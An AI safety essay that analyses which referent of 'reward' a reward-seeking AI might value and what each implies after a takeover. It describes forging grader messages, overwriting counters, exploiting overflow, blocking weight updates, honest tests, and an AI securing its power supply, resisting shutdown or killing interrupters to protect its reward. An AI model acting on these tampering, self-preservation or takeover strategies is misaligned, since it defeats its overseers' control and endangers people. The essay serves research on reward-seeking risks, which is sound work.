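# What a reward-seeking AI means by reward, and how that shapes its behavior after takeover

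## What can "reward" refer to in a trained AI?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI by scoring what it does. The AI attempts a task, a scoring procedure turns the result into a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the AI to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Engineers have used this method to teach programs to play board games and control robots, and AI companies use it to teach language models to write software.

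An AI that has gone through this process might become reward-seeking, meaning that it values reward for its own sake and not the task its trainers wanted reward to measure. Researchers disagree about whether training tends to produce such AIs. A reward-seeking AI could want any of several things in a training system that engineers casually call the reward: an electrical message, a number in memory, the result of a single attempt, or an amount that could always be larger. Whichever of these it wants is the referent of reward. While people run the training, an observer would have trouble telling from an AI's behavior which referent it had. Once the AI had escaped human control, the referent could determine whether it stayed inactive or kept gathering resources indefinitely.

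Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto give the formal picture in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. An agent and its environment interact in time steps. At each step the agent receives some representation of the environment's state and picks an action, and one step later it receives a single number, the reward. A chess program might get 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. A robot that collects soda cans might get 1 per can and −3 whenever its battery dies and someone has to rescue it. Where the activity breaks up naturally into separate runs, such as games, each run is an episode, and in the simplest case the sum of its rewards is the return:

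G = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T

Here T is the last step of the episode. Many systems give later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward k steps further away by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1.

Sutton and Barto treat the computation of reward as outside the agent, even when the hardware that does it is inside the robot's body. They reason that reward defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it arbitrarily. This is a sensible convention for designing algorithms, but a machine doesn't have to follow it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) point out in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that reward is typically computed by a program on a nearby computer, and a capable enough AI might edit that program.

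### From a patch to a change in the weights

A language model might be trained to repair software. In one episode, it gets a code repository and a note that the program misreads certain dates. It opens files, changes some lines, runs the program a few times and hands in a patch. A grader then runs ten tests on the patch. Seven pass, so the score is 0.7.

Actual training setups look much like this. *Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation* (2026) describes a score equal to the fraction of tests that a program passes. The score drops to zero if the program violates certain constraints on how it should solve the problem. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) describes a setup in which a patch either passes or fails, and a confirmed hack counts as a failure even if it passes the tests.

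The score now has to reach the training code. If the grader runs on another machine, the 0.7 crosses a network as a pattern of voltages or light pulses. The signal is the physical event that carries the score to the learning system. The training code writes what it receives into memory as a 32-bit number. The counter is the memory location that holds this number, or one that holds a running total of many rewards. The signal and the counter are different objects from the score, and even the value changes slightly, because a standard 32-bit number cannot hold 0.7 exactly. The nearest value it can hold is about 0.69999999.

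Next the training code calculates the return. When the only reward comes at the end of the episode, the return equals the score. If the trainers had also subtracted 0.01 for each command the model ran, and it had run twenty, the return would be 0.5.

A return says little by itself about whether to encourage the behavior behind it, because the task may have been easy. So the trainers have the model attempt the same task several times and compare the attempts. Say that four attempts earn 0.7, 0.4, 1.0 and 0.3. The mean is 0.6. Subtracting it gives each attempt's advantage, the number that sets how strongly training reinforces or weakens the attempt:

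Aᵢ = Rᵢ − mean(R), which comes to +0.1, −0.2, +0.4 and −0.3

The algorithm then changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so that the choices in attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and the choices in the other attempts become less likely. The reward chain is the series of steps from the patch through the grade, the signal and the stored number to this change in the weights.

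Training therefore changes the model according to the advantage, which is a different number from the reward. If the other three attempts had scored 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, the same patch, still scoring 0.7, would have had an advantage of −0.2, and training would have discouraged it. In the pass-or-fail method, every passing attempt has an advantage of 1 minus the group's mean, which is 0.75 if two of eight attempts pass and 0.25 if six do. If all eight pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the comparison, so that method keeps only groups that contain both successes and failures.

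### Where a desire for reward could attach

An AI that values the signal wants a certain physical event to occur at the learning system's input. One that values the counter wants a memory location to hold a high number, and cares about the wire only as a way to get the number there. If somebody writes a high number into memory and then unplugs the wire, only the AI that values the counter gets what it wants.

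The score computed for an episode belongs to a single attempt. Once the training code has settled the return for the date bug, that return can't be raised any further. The score can mean either the number the training code actually computes, which a forged message from the grader would raise, or the number the grading rules assign to the work, which a forged message would not change. In *Scheming AIs*, a long study of whether AIs might fake good behavior during training, Carlsmith (2023) makes a related distinction between "concrete" reward processes, which run somewhere in the physical world, and "platonic" ones, such as the verdict a hypothetical panel of evaluators would give. An AI that cares about a concrete process has a clear reason to interfere with it. Carlsmith finds it much less clear what an AI that cares about a platonic one would do.

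The last possible referent is a number that can always be larger, which isn't tied to any particular step in the chain. Training that favored 0.7 over 0.4 and 1.0 over 0.7 might have given the model the goal of getting ever higher numbers. The grader's scale stops at 1, but the model's goal may have no upper limit.

An AI could also want something at either end of the chain. At the start is the person who wrote the ten tests because they wanted dates to come out right, and the AI might value that person's approval. In *Reward button alignment*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes considers a similar setup, in which the reward is wired to a physical button on a wall. He expects that after a few presses, a future AI that learned roughly as brains do would want the person to press the button, much as a person who has tried an addictive drug wants it again. He expects this because the press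 is easy for the AI to notice and reliably comes just before the reward.

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Michael Cohen and colleagues study an idealized agent that has to work out its goal from what it observes. If people send it a large reward to indicate that something in the world pleases them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what pleased them, and no observation can refute this. The paper does not establish which of the explanations that fit the evidence a real training process would favor.

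The last step in the chain is the weight update. Carlsmith's possible reward-seekers include an AI that tries to make training reinforce its current behavior. In the coding example, the advantage is relative to the group, so a model that wanted reinforcement would gain whenever the other attempts at the date bug went badly. Those attempts wouldn't matter to a model that wanted a high score for its own.

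### Hacking, tampering and wireheading

Researchers have several terms for misbehavior around reward and use them in slightly different ways. Suppose the coding model writes a patch that recognizes the only ten dates the tests use and returns the expected answers for them. The grader works exactly as designed, but it gives a useless patch a score of 1.0. Researchers call this reward hacking, or gaming the reward. Everitt and colleagues reserve the term reward tampering for inappropriate influence on the process that computes, carries or records the reward. An AI can tamper with the function that computes the reward, for example by rewriting the grader so that it always returns 1. It can also tamper with the information that function receives, for example by feeding an unaltered grader a false log of the test run.

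Wireheading is when an agent sets its own reward directly instead of earning it through the task. The term goes back to a 1954 experiment in which James Olds and Peter Milner placed electrodes in the brains of rats. The rats could stimulate themselves by pressing a lever, and according to Everitt and colleagues, they did so to the point of forgetting to eat and sleep. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) treats wireheading as a form of reward hacking in which the agent manipulates the measurement. Under Everitt and colleagues' narrower usage, the special-cased dates are not tampering. The label matters less than the remedy. Better tests fix the special-cased dates but don't stop a model that can write to the trainer's memory.

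### Why the referents agree until the AI has control

While people guard the grader, the network and the memory, the coding model can affect the reward process only through the patch it writes. A good patch pleases the person, earns a high score, produces a strong signal, puts a high value in the counter and usually brings a favorable update. Carlsmith argues more generally that during training, doing well by one part of the reward process goes closely with doing well by the others, so for many purposes they can be lumped together. He compares this to an engineer who wants good performance reviews for their own sake. As long as the only way to get them is to make good widgets, it hardly matters whether the engineer cares about the manager's opinion or the entry in the personnel file.

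In ordinary work, models that value different kinds of reward would behave differently only in marginal cases. For example, a model that valued the person's approval might leave the ten dates alone if it expected someone to read the patch, while a model that valued the score would exploit them.

Takeover here means that an AI gains control that humans cannot reverse. Carlsmith uses the word similarly, for a full-blown disempowerment of humanity. After takeover, the links are no longer guarded, so the AI can act on any of them, and the desires no longer all favor the same actions. The table lists five things the coding model could do and shows which desires each would satisfy. "Return" has its concrete sense here, the figure that the training code computes.

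| What the AI does | Person's approval | Signal | Counter | Episode's return | Weight update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a patch that passes every test | Usually | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if other attempts did worse |
| Rewrites the grader to return 1 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if other attempts did worse |
| Forges the message from grader to trainer | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if other attempts did worse |
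| Overwrites the stored number before the trainer reads it | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if other attempts did worse |
| Edits its own weights | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Interfering with one link satisfies a desire aimed at that link or a later one, but not one aimed at an earlier link. Everitt and colleagues formalize this with causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. In their terms, an agent has an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its reward. Influencing something can therefore be an instrumental goal only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from the agent's decision to the reward. If an AI values the counter, the grader and the network both lie on that path. The memory chip is not on the path to the person's approval, so an AI that values that approval would gain nothing by overwriting the chip.

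The table has no column for wanting an ever larger number because the first four acts all serve that desire, but none fully satisfies it. A forged message can contain 1, 1,000, or any other number the format allows.

### The Lebowski theorem

The "Lebowski theorem" of Joscha Bach, a German cognitive scientist and AI researcher, holds that no superintelligent AI (one far more capable than any human) will bother with a task that is harder than hacking its own reward function. Bach named it after the contented idler in the film *The Big Lebowski*. If he is right, a reward-seeking AI that escaped human control would set its reward to the maximum and do nothing more.

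Bach's remark is a quip, but part of it has a proof. Africa and Ting assume that rewards run from 0 to 1, that the agent always has available some action which makes its observed reward 1, and that honest work never brings more than some amount r below 1 on average. Tampering at every step is then worth

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

Taking one honest step and then tampering forever is worth at most r + γ/(1 − γ). Tampering from the start is worth at least 1 − r more, which is always positive, so it is the best policy. For example, a coding model that earns 0.7 per step honestly loses 0.3 in reward with each honest step.

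The conclusion follows from the assumptions, but it depends mainly on the one about what the agent maximizes. In Africa and Ting's model, the agent maximizes observed reward, a number computed from whatever it observes, however the observation came about. The proof therefore assumes from the start that "reward" refers to something close to the signal. If the AI instead wants the person's approval, hacking the reward function gains it nothing, because the person is no more pleased than before. The same is true if it wants a favorable verdict under the original grading rules. If it wants a larger number, the hack works, but the AI never becomes Bach's idler, because it always prefers a hack that makes the number larger still.

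"Do no more" is a separate claim, and it is shaky even when reward means the signal. The proof assumes that the AI can tamper in every state, which ignores power cuts and people attacking the hardware. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that an AI that had clamped its signal at the maximum could still have reason to gather resources to keep it there. In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes considers what an AI that wanted button presses would do with power. He says this is hard to know, but expects that it would probably want to wipe out most or all humans to stop them from meddling with the button. Bach also starts from an AI that wants reward, but concludes that it would be idle.

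In an essay on wireheading, Brian Tomasik (2014) expects simple reward learners to wirehead only by accident and then get stuck, like a light-seeking robot pressed against a bulb. He thinks sophisticated AIs with goals about the outside world would avoid wireheading and probably expand into space. The difference depends on whether an agent rates a plan by its present goals or by the value it will report after carrying out the plan. If it uses the future reported value, it will rewrite its own code to report the maximum. An agent using its present goals will decline, because the rewrite would stop it from pursuing them. Tomasik acknowledges that this is speculative.

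Tomasik's division doesn't easily accommodate an AI whose goal is to keep a certain counter at its maximum. The memory chip that stores the counter is part of the outside world, so an AI could understand the world accurately, rate every plan by its present goals, and still have this goal. It would overwrite the counter without deceiving itself, then protect the chip with all the competence Tomasik ascribes to the other sort of agent.

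### What else a referent has to specify

Identifying which link in the chain the AI cares about doesn't fully specify what it wants. Three further facts can change what the AI does, and the description "it wants the counter to be high" is compatible with any combination of them.

One difference is whether the wanted quantity has a maximum. Once the quantity reaches it, the desire is saturated, meaning nothing the AI does can raise the quantity further. The date bug's score saturates at 1.0 and a standard 32-bit floating-point counter at about 3.4 × 10³⁸, but a number in the abstract has no maximum. Africa and Ting produced something close to saturation when they let small language models grade their own work and used the grade as the reward. On one-sentence news summaries, Llama-3.1-8B's reward rose to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy stayed near 0.05. With an outside grader, reward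 and accuracy were both about 0.20. The experiment shows where training pushes a model that controls its own grade, but not whether the model wanted anything or, if it did, which link it wanted.

An AI that wants "a high counter" could also differ in which counters it cares about. The coding model's trainers may run thousands of copies, each with its own counter, and the AI might care about one of them, all of them, or even counters that nobody has built yet. Byrnes writes that the AI in his button example might make humans press the button repeatedly, be content with a robot that presses it, or build more buttons, each wired back to the AI. An AI that builds more buttons could already be getting as much reward as one button can give and still have a reason to build another.

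The last fact is how the AI adds up reward over time. It might want its counter to reach the maximum once, which could take a millisecond. It might want the highest return for the present episode and care about nothing after that. Or it might want as much reward as possible over all future time. Carlsmith warns that people assume this last desire too quickly, although training directly pushes a model only toward reward within the episode. How the AI adds up reward matters even when the reward at each moment is already at its maximum. In Africa and Ting's sum, with γ at 0.99, a signal that stays at 1 forever adds up to 100. If there is also a one percent chance at every step that somebody permanently shuts the machine off, the expected sum falls to about 50. An AI that adds up its reward this way could therefore nearly double its expected total by making sure that nobody can shut it off.

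## What would an AI do with a signal or a counter that has a highest value?

Suppose the coding model has taken over and controls the grader, the training computer, the network between them and the power supply. It needs an event to keep happening if it values the signal, or a number to stay unchanged if it values the counter. Both have a highest value, which the model could probably reach within seconds. Its behavior afterwards would depend on how long that value lasts without intervention and on what could lower it.

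### How long each one lasts

The signal for the date bug lasted a tiny fraction of a second. A model that values signals could write a short program that repeatedly sends the trainer the highest possible score. Running it takes no intelligence, but it does require electricity and a working sender, cable and receiver. Hardware wears out, so something would have to keep replacing the parts.

A counter keeps its value until something changes it, so in principle the model could write a high number into the trainer's memory and be finished. In practice, the training program would soon overwrite that number with the next attempt's score unless the model stopped it. Closing the program wouldn't work, because the operating system would then reclaim the memory and give it to other software.

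A power cut would also erase a counter held in ordinary computer memory. This memory stores each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away, so the hardware has to restore it many times a second. At the level of the chip, the counter therefore depends on constant electrical activity, much as the signal does. A number in a file on a disk can last for years with the power off.

Training systems often also write rewards to log files so that engineers can review a run. The logged reward and the reward used in training start out equal, but an AI could want either one. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, describes an AI that wants the reward used in training and would overwrite it even if the logged reward stayed low. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* considers an AI that wants a higher number in the log files and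 could get it without changing the reward used in training.

The AI that values the log would have much less to maintain after takeover than the AI that values the number used in training. The first could write its number to a disk, unplug the disk and lock it in a vault. The number used in training has a function only while training runs, so if the second AI wants high numbers to keep going into updates, it has to keep a training system running. Its counter then needs the same sort of maintenance as a signal.

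A deployed model may have no live reward counter. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a trained agent keeps acting to get the rewards it expects, even if they never come. If so, the coding model might restart its old training system after takeover to have a counter to fill, or it might decide that an old log file was what it had wanted all along. We can't predict which from knowing only that it values the counter.

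In 2016 *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early survey of research questions in the field, gave the example of a game-playing agent that tampers with the sensor that counts its score. The survey predicted that an agent that found an easy way to get high reward by hacking would not be inclined to stop. That is plausible if the reward is a signal, because the agent has to produce each new one, but if the reward is a counter in a vault, already at its highest value, the agent has no reason to repeat the hack.

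### Where the highest value comes from

The grader scores patches from 0 to 1, but the wire and the memory can carry much larger numbers. The highest reward the model can get therefore depends on where it interferes.

If the coding model only gives the grader a false test log, it can't get more than 1.0, because the grader has no higher score to give. Everitt and colleagues equate this kind of tampering with the "delusion box" problem that Ring and Orseau raised in 2011. A delusion box for the coding model would sit between the test run and the grader and report ten passes whatever the patch did. If the model instead rewrites the grader or forges the message to the trainer, the limit of 1.0 no longer applies.

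Everitt and colleagues use an example throughout their paper that makes the differences between these limits clearer. An agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid, and its reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. If it does the task as intended, its reward at each step can't exceed the number of diamonds that exist. If it can feed the reward function a false picture of the grid, it can show a diamond on every square of the goal area, so the limit is the number of squares in that area. If it can rewrite the reward function, the limit is the largest number the reward's format can represent.

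The trainer in the date-bug example stores rewards as standard 32-bit floating-point numbers. One bit gives the sign, eight bits give an exponent e, and 23 bits give a fraction f between 0 and 1. For ordinary positive numbers the value is

(1 + f) × 2^(e − 127)

Ordinary numbers can have exponents up to 254. The largest has that exponent and every bit of its fraction set to 1, which makes it (2 − 2⁻²³) × 2¹²⁷, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The format reserves the exponent 255 for special values: infinity if the fraction is zero, and "not a number" otherwise. No number in the format exceeds infinity. A computer returns "not a number" for a meaningless calculation such as infinity minus infinity.

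So this counter's highest value could be either infinity or 3.4 × 10³⁸. An AI that seeks the largest possible stored value would write infinity, while one that seeks a large quantity of reward might regard infinity as an error code and prefer the finite number. Training would rarely, if ever, have given an AI a reason to favor either.

Infinity also causes trouble if the training program is still running. Suppose the model gives the 0.7 attempt an infinite reward and leaves the other three attempts at 0.4, 1.0 and 0.3. The group's mean is now infinite. The advantage of the altered attempt is infinity minus infinity, which is not a number, and the other three advantages are minus infinity. Unless the training code checks for such values, they spread into the weights and the model stops producing sensible output. The largest finite number is hardly safer, because it gives an advantage of about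 2.6 × 10³⁸, and doubling that produces infinity. A model that planned to protect its counter would have to block the weight update before it filled the counter.

A single memory error could also sharply lower a counter that is at its highest value. Stray radiation occasionally flips a bit in computer memory. In a 32-bit floating-point number, flipping the leading bit of the exponent turns the highest finite value, 3.4 × 10³⁸, into 0.99999994, and turns infinity into exactly 1. Flipping the sign bit turns the highest value into the lowest. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes an agent with an incentive to block any physical process that could corrupt its reward function, and an AI that valued a counter would have the same sort of incentive to shield the chip. This would take little effort, because many servers already use memory that corrects single flipped bits, and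 the AI could compare several copies and repair any that differed.

Honest work would never bring a running total near this maximum. A 32-bit floating-point counter can represent every whole number up to 16,777,216, but the next one it can represent is 16,777,218. If the total is 16,777,216 and the model earns one more point, the exact sum falls halfway between the two, and the standard rounding rule rounds it down to 16,777,216. At one point per second, the coding model would reach this total in about 194 days, and every later success would leave the counter unchanged. An AI that could only earn single points would then have reached saturation, while one that could write to memory could still raise the counter to its much higher maximum.

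A signal that uses the same format has the same limit per message. But an AI that wants "a high signal" might also want more messages per second. A link that carries ten billion bits per second can deliver about 300 million 32-bit numbers each second, and fewer in practice, because each message needs an address and other overhead. To get more, the AI would need a faster link or a second one.

### Counters that wrap around

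Programmers often keep running totals as integers with a fixed number of bits. An unsigned 32-bit integer, which can't be negative, runs from 0 to 4,294,967,295. If a program adds 1 to a counter at that maximum, the result doesn't fit, and on most machines the counter returns to 0, as a car's odometer goes from 999999 to 000000. A signed 32-bit integer, which can be negative, goes from its maximum of 2,147,483,647 to its minimum of −2,147,483,648.

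A counter's behavior at its highest value depends on the programming language. Java's integers wrap around to their lowest value, while MATLAB's built-in integers stay at their maximum. Python's integers can keep growing until the computer runs out of memory, so an AI with a Python counter could raise the limit by adding memory.

Once the coding model had filled a signed counter that wraps, one more point would take the total from the highest possible value to the lowest. If the model wanted a high total, it would then have a reason to make sure that it never earned reward again, so it would avoid the work that training had used the total to encourage.

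The trick also works in reverse, because subtracting 1 from an unsigned counter at 0 makes it jump to 4,294,967,295. Suppose the trainers deduct a whole point for each command the model runs, and keep the total in such a counter. The model could bring the counter to its highest value by running one unnecessary command when the total was 0, without taking over anything or writing to memory. If the training code then used the total as the reward, it would strongly reinforce running that command.

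### Two programs that exploited a number

Automated searches have found errors of this kind. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand stories from researchers who breed computer programs by keeping the best performers and varying them. One comes from Robert Feldt, who in 1997 tried to evolve a program to brake landing aircraft. The aircraft hooks onto a cable, and the program controls how hard the system holds the cable back.

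*Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998) describes the task in detail. Each program set the brake pressure once for every ten meters of cable. A simulator then calculated what would happen to the aircraft, and the program received penalties if the aircraft stopped too late, if the force on the cable exceeded 360 kilonewtons, if the pilot experienced more than 2.8 times the force of gravity, or if the aircraft's structure couldn't withstand the strain. The score was the total penalty, so a perfect score was zero.

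Feldt expected the search to take many generations. According to Lehman and colleagues, it produced nearly perfect programs almost at once, even for heavy bombers. The programs braked so violently that the force became too large for the simulator to store. The stored number rolled over, sometimes to zero. A force of zero meant no strain on the cable, the plane or the pilot, so the program got a perfect score. The real problem was much harder. In the study that Feldt published, 80 evolved controllers each faced 10,000 test landings. The best controller failed 392 of them, and the average controller failed about 1,300.

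Rolling over to zero is how integers behave, though Lehman and colleagues call this a floating-point overflow. A standard floating-point number that grows too large becomes infinity, which would have received the worst penalty. Perhaps the simulator converted the force to an integer at some point. Whatever the cause, the controllers acted only through the brakes, and the error arose in the simulator's arithmetic, so locking the memory that held the score would have made no difference.

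An agent may be able to change the memory from inside a task. Everitt and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making the right sequence of moves. A capable agent could perhaps use it to set the score directly.

The second case is older and closer to reward tampering. EURISKO was a program that Douglas Lenat built at Stanford to discover new concepts and new heuristics, or rules of thumb, for finding more. Its subjects included mathematics, chip design and a war game about fleets of spaceships. Each concept had a number called its Worth. The journalist George Johnson reports that the maximum Worth was 1000, and that the Worth of one weapon in the war game fell from 500 to 100 after EURISKO found that armor easily stopped it.

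Lenat reports in *EURISKO* (1983) that one of the first heuristics the program wrote for itself, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. He couldn't at first see what made the rule so good, but after monitoring it closely he found that whenever EURISKO made a new conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. The rule falsified the information behind the number rather than writing 999 into its own record. The coding model would do the same if it gave its grader a false test log.

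Lenat found this kind of cheating particularly hard to prevent, because EURISKO's rules had full access to the program's code and could alter any safeguard he put there. He eventually moved a small part of the code to a protected level that the rest of the system couldn't modify. This remedy works only if someone other than the program controls the protected level, and after an AI takeover no one else would.

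H59 and the braking controllers are evidence that a search guided by a number will find ways to move the number. They had no desires, so they aren't evidence of what an AI that desired that number would do once it had reached the top. H59 does point to one complication. As Lenat describes the rule, it had no condition about its own Worth, so it would have kept claiming credit at 1000 as it did at 500. A trained AI might likewise keep habits that once served a desire, even after the desire is fully satisfied. The coding model could fill its counter and then keep writing patches because training had made that automatic.

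### After the number reaches its maximum

An AI whose counter is at its highest value can't raise it further with more computers, better patches or a more generous grader. This part of the Lebowski theorem holds for any referent with a highest value. An AI that values the signal is in nearly the same position, except that it has to keep sending the signal.

Bostrom argues that an AI with its signal clamped at the maximum would still gather resources. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* makes a similar argument. In it, an AI that understands its own training notices that each past success ended with a high value being written to a certain memory location. It concludes that it can skip the tasks and write the value itself, much as a grown grizzly bear can take fish from its trainer's hands without doing the tricks. It could then have the maximum reward at every time step, forever,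 instead of only occasionally by doing the tasks. Training has shaped it to maximize the sum of all its future rewards, and any interruption would reduce that sum. People might switch it off, the electricity might fail, and parts will need replacing. To guard against all this, the AI might have to control much of human society and its economy.

The argument shifts from a counter to a stream of reward. Once a memory location holds the highest value, the AI doesn't need to rewrite it at every step. The need for endless upkeep comes from summing reward over future time, so it doesn't arise for an AI that wants its counter to reach the maximum just once. If the AI wants the counter to stay there for as long as possible, the argument applies equally to the counter and the signal. A counter takes less work to maintain, but the AI could still lose the maximum value.

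How much the AI would do to protect its number depends on how it treats small risks. Suppose it has shielded the chip, made copies and secured the power, and the chance of ever losing the number is one in a million. Everything else it could do, including settling other planets, can then add at most a millionth of what it already expects to have. An AI that always takes the better option, however slightly better, would do it anyway, because it has no other use for the resources. A limit on how much reward the AI wants isn't enough to make it stop. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* relies on the related idea that an AI still under human control has little to gain from a takeover if it already gets almost the maximum reward. But the essay's example AI would still consider a takeover if it became more confident of succeeding than of continuing to receive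 its reward. To stop adding protection, an AI must also ignore risks below some threshold, or find that more protection creates more risk than it removes. The second condition is plausible, since every new guard, factory or copy of the AI could malfunction and reach the chip.

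## What would it do if it valued the score computed for an episode?

An AI that values a counter has a reason to protect it for as long as the hardware exists. The score for an episode covers only one attempt at one task, so an AI that values this score might have nothing left to protect once the attempt ends, even if it controls the world at that moment. Whether anything is left to protect depends on where the episode ends and on which of several numbers the AI regards as its score.

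### Where an episode begins and ends

When training judges a single action, it counts only the rewards from that action onward:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … + γ^(T−t) r_T

Here t is the step at which the model acts, T is the last step of the episode and γ is the discount factor. In the version of the date-bug task that deducts 0.01 per command, the undiscounted return at the first of the model's twenty commands is 0.5. At the eleventh it is 0.6, because ten deductions have already happened and no longer count toward it.

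The formula includes nothing after step T, so if the patch crashes a customer's server a week after that step, the return stays the same. Engineers choose T when they write the training code. They might end the episode when the model submits its patch, after 200 commands, or after a month of work on the same program.

The natural-looking unit that engineers call an episode may differ from the one that training pushes a model to care about. Carlsmith calls the first the "intuitive episode" and the second the "incentivized episode". The incentivized episode is the stretch of time over which training penalizes a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. He cites a 2020 experiment by Krueger and colleagues in which each day was an episode, and an agent could either take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. Agents trained with a simple policy-gradient method,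 from the same broad family as the coding model's training, learned to take the point. Agents trained with Q-learning sometimes learned to give the points away, although the researchers had set the method to ignore reward from later days. In one set of five Q-learning agents, two gave the points away almost 90 percent of the time.

Redwood Research defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, which need not match a single transcript. Suppose the coding model's patch special-cases the ten test dates, and the trainers then ask whether it cheated and score its answer separately. The transcript now contains two episodes. A model that values only the current episode's score has good reason to confess when it answers, because it no longer values the patch's score.

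Carlsmith calls an AI with this sort of desire a "reward-on-the-episode seeker". It understands how its training works and values, as an end in itself, doing well by some part of the process that scores the episode. He stresses that it matters which part the AI values, since one such AI might falsify sensor readings while another might alter numbers in a database. The term doesn't cover an AI that wants as much reward as possible over all time.

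The time limit gives people some protection. Carlsmith points out that if no AI could take over for at least six months and episodes are shorter than that, a reward-on-the-episode seeker has no reason to help prepare a takeover. It would even report another AI's plot if reporting raised its score. Redwood Research likewise thinks that an AI scored after a short task is unlikely to disempower humans before then. The danger is greater if the AI treats its whole deployment as one episode, or if AIs in different episodes collude. Suppose that the coding model's episode is a year spent maintaining a large company's software, with the date bug as one of the jobs, and that the model takes over partway through.

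### Three scores for one patch

An AI could mean any of three numbers by the score for its work. The first score is the number the training code computes when the episode ends. The final score is the number on record after any later corrections. The untampered score is the number the original grader would give the work if nobody interfered with the grading. On the date bug alone, these scores can differ as follows.

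| What happens | First score | Final score | Untampered score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patch passes seven of the ten tests | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| The patch special-cases the test dates, and an engineer later changes the score to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The patch passes seven tests, the model forges a score of 1, and nobody notices | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| The model forges the same score, and an engineer later changes it to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |

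The special-cased patch keeps an untampered score of 1 because the tests themselves are flawed. An AI that wants the untampered score would leave the grader alone but still exploit weak tests.

Developers might be able to tell some of these desires apart before a takeover. Carlsmith and Redwood Research both discuss "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer an AI control over its own training process inside a sealed environment and watch whether it sets its reward to the maximum. An AI that wants the first score should accept, even if it knows the developers will retrain it afterwards. One that wants the final score should hesitate if it expects the developers to lower it later. One that wants the untampered score has no reason to accept. A refusal therefore wouldn't prove that a model doesn't care about reward. Redwood Research adds that the AI may not believe the offer, since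 the developers could interrupt it as soon as it misbehaved.

### If it wants the first score

After takeover, the coding model could forge a perfect score for its year of work and end the episode. Nothing that happened later could change what the training code had first computed, so the AI would lose nothing it cared about if people broke into the datacenter an hour afterwards and replaced the score with −1. An AI with this goal is about as close as a capable reward-seeking AI gets to Bach's contented idler.

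The AI might wait a long time before forging its score, however. Suppose the forgery has a 99 percent chance of working now, and 1,000 more steps of preparation would raise the chance to 99.9 percent. An AI that doesn't discount later reward would wait, and might then find another reason to wait. With a discount factor γ of 0.999, a reward 1,000 steps away is worth 37 percent as much as one now, so the AI would forge the score at once. An AI that will want nothing after its episode can still do great damage during it, for example by killing anyone who might interrupt the forgery.

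It also has no reason to prepare defenses that outlast the episode, so survivors might return to the datacenter and switch everything off. In that case, the AI would never have had the irreversible control that defines takeover. This seems quite likely if the episode was short, but if the AI spent decades making the forgery certain, there may be no survivors.

The AI's next actions depend on what starts it again. A language model runs only when some program sends it input. If nothing starts another episode, the model takes no further actions and its power goes unused.

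More plausibly, the training system's scheduler keeps drawing tasks from a queue. Each new episode then starts with the same weights, and the model wants the score for that episode. It finds the grader unguarded, forges a perfect score and finishes, perhaps within seconds, and the scheduler starts the next episode. This could continue until the hardware failed.

The AI might let its hardware fail even while getting perfect scores. Suppose the cooling system needs a repair that would keep the datacenter running for another year but slightly lower the current episode's score. The AI that could make the repair wouldn't benefit from it, much like the agent that could give 10 points to the next day's agent. *IID vs Myopia*, a LessWrong post, says that strategies spanning episodes have no benefit in episodic training, so a model doesn't need to learn them. A Redwood Research post (2026) considers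 reward-seeking AIs that try to cooperate across episodes, each expecting the others to reason the same way. It argues that training would remove this tendency because such an AI would sometimes give up reward in the current episode.

That prediction is fragile, because the AI would be indifferent to a repair that didn't affect the current episode's score. Any slight concern for later episodes, or a habit of fixing broken equipment, would then be enough for it to make the repair.

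An AI that cared only about its score in the current episode would have no reason to schedule new ones, because another attempt can't raise this attempt's score. An AI that instead wanted a high score in every episode might schedule them endlessly, because it would value many records of reward rather than one.

The AI could also try to keep the current episode from ending. If the only reward comes at the end, this would earn it nothing, because the training code would never compute a score. But if it gets a reward at every step, a longer episode earns more. Suppose the code allows 200 steps and the model, now in control, gives itself 1 point at each. Its undiscounted return is 200. Changing the limit to two billion steps raises the return to two billion, and removing the limit lets the return grow without end. An AI that seemed to want only a good score on a short task would then have a reason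 to defend a datacenter indefinitely. Discounting greatly weakens this incentive. With γ at 0.99, 200 steps are worth about 87 and an endless episode is worth 100.

Changing the limit helps only if the AI defines an episode as whatever the current code treats as one. If it uses its trainers' definition, step 201 isn't part of any episode, and it wouldn't value reward there.

### If it wants the final score

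Trainers sometimes change a score after the episode. Suppose an engineer reads the special-cased patch a week later, changes its score from a perfect 1 to 0 and runs the weight update again. Training now discourages what the model did. Many such corrections would favor a model that acts as if the score after review were the one that counts.

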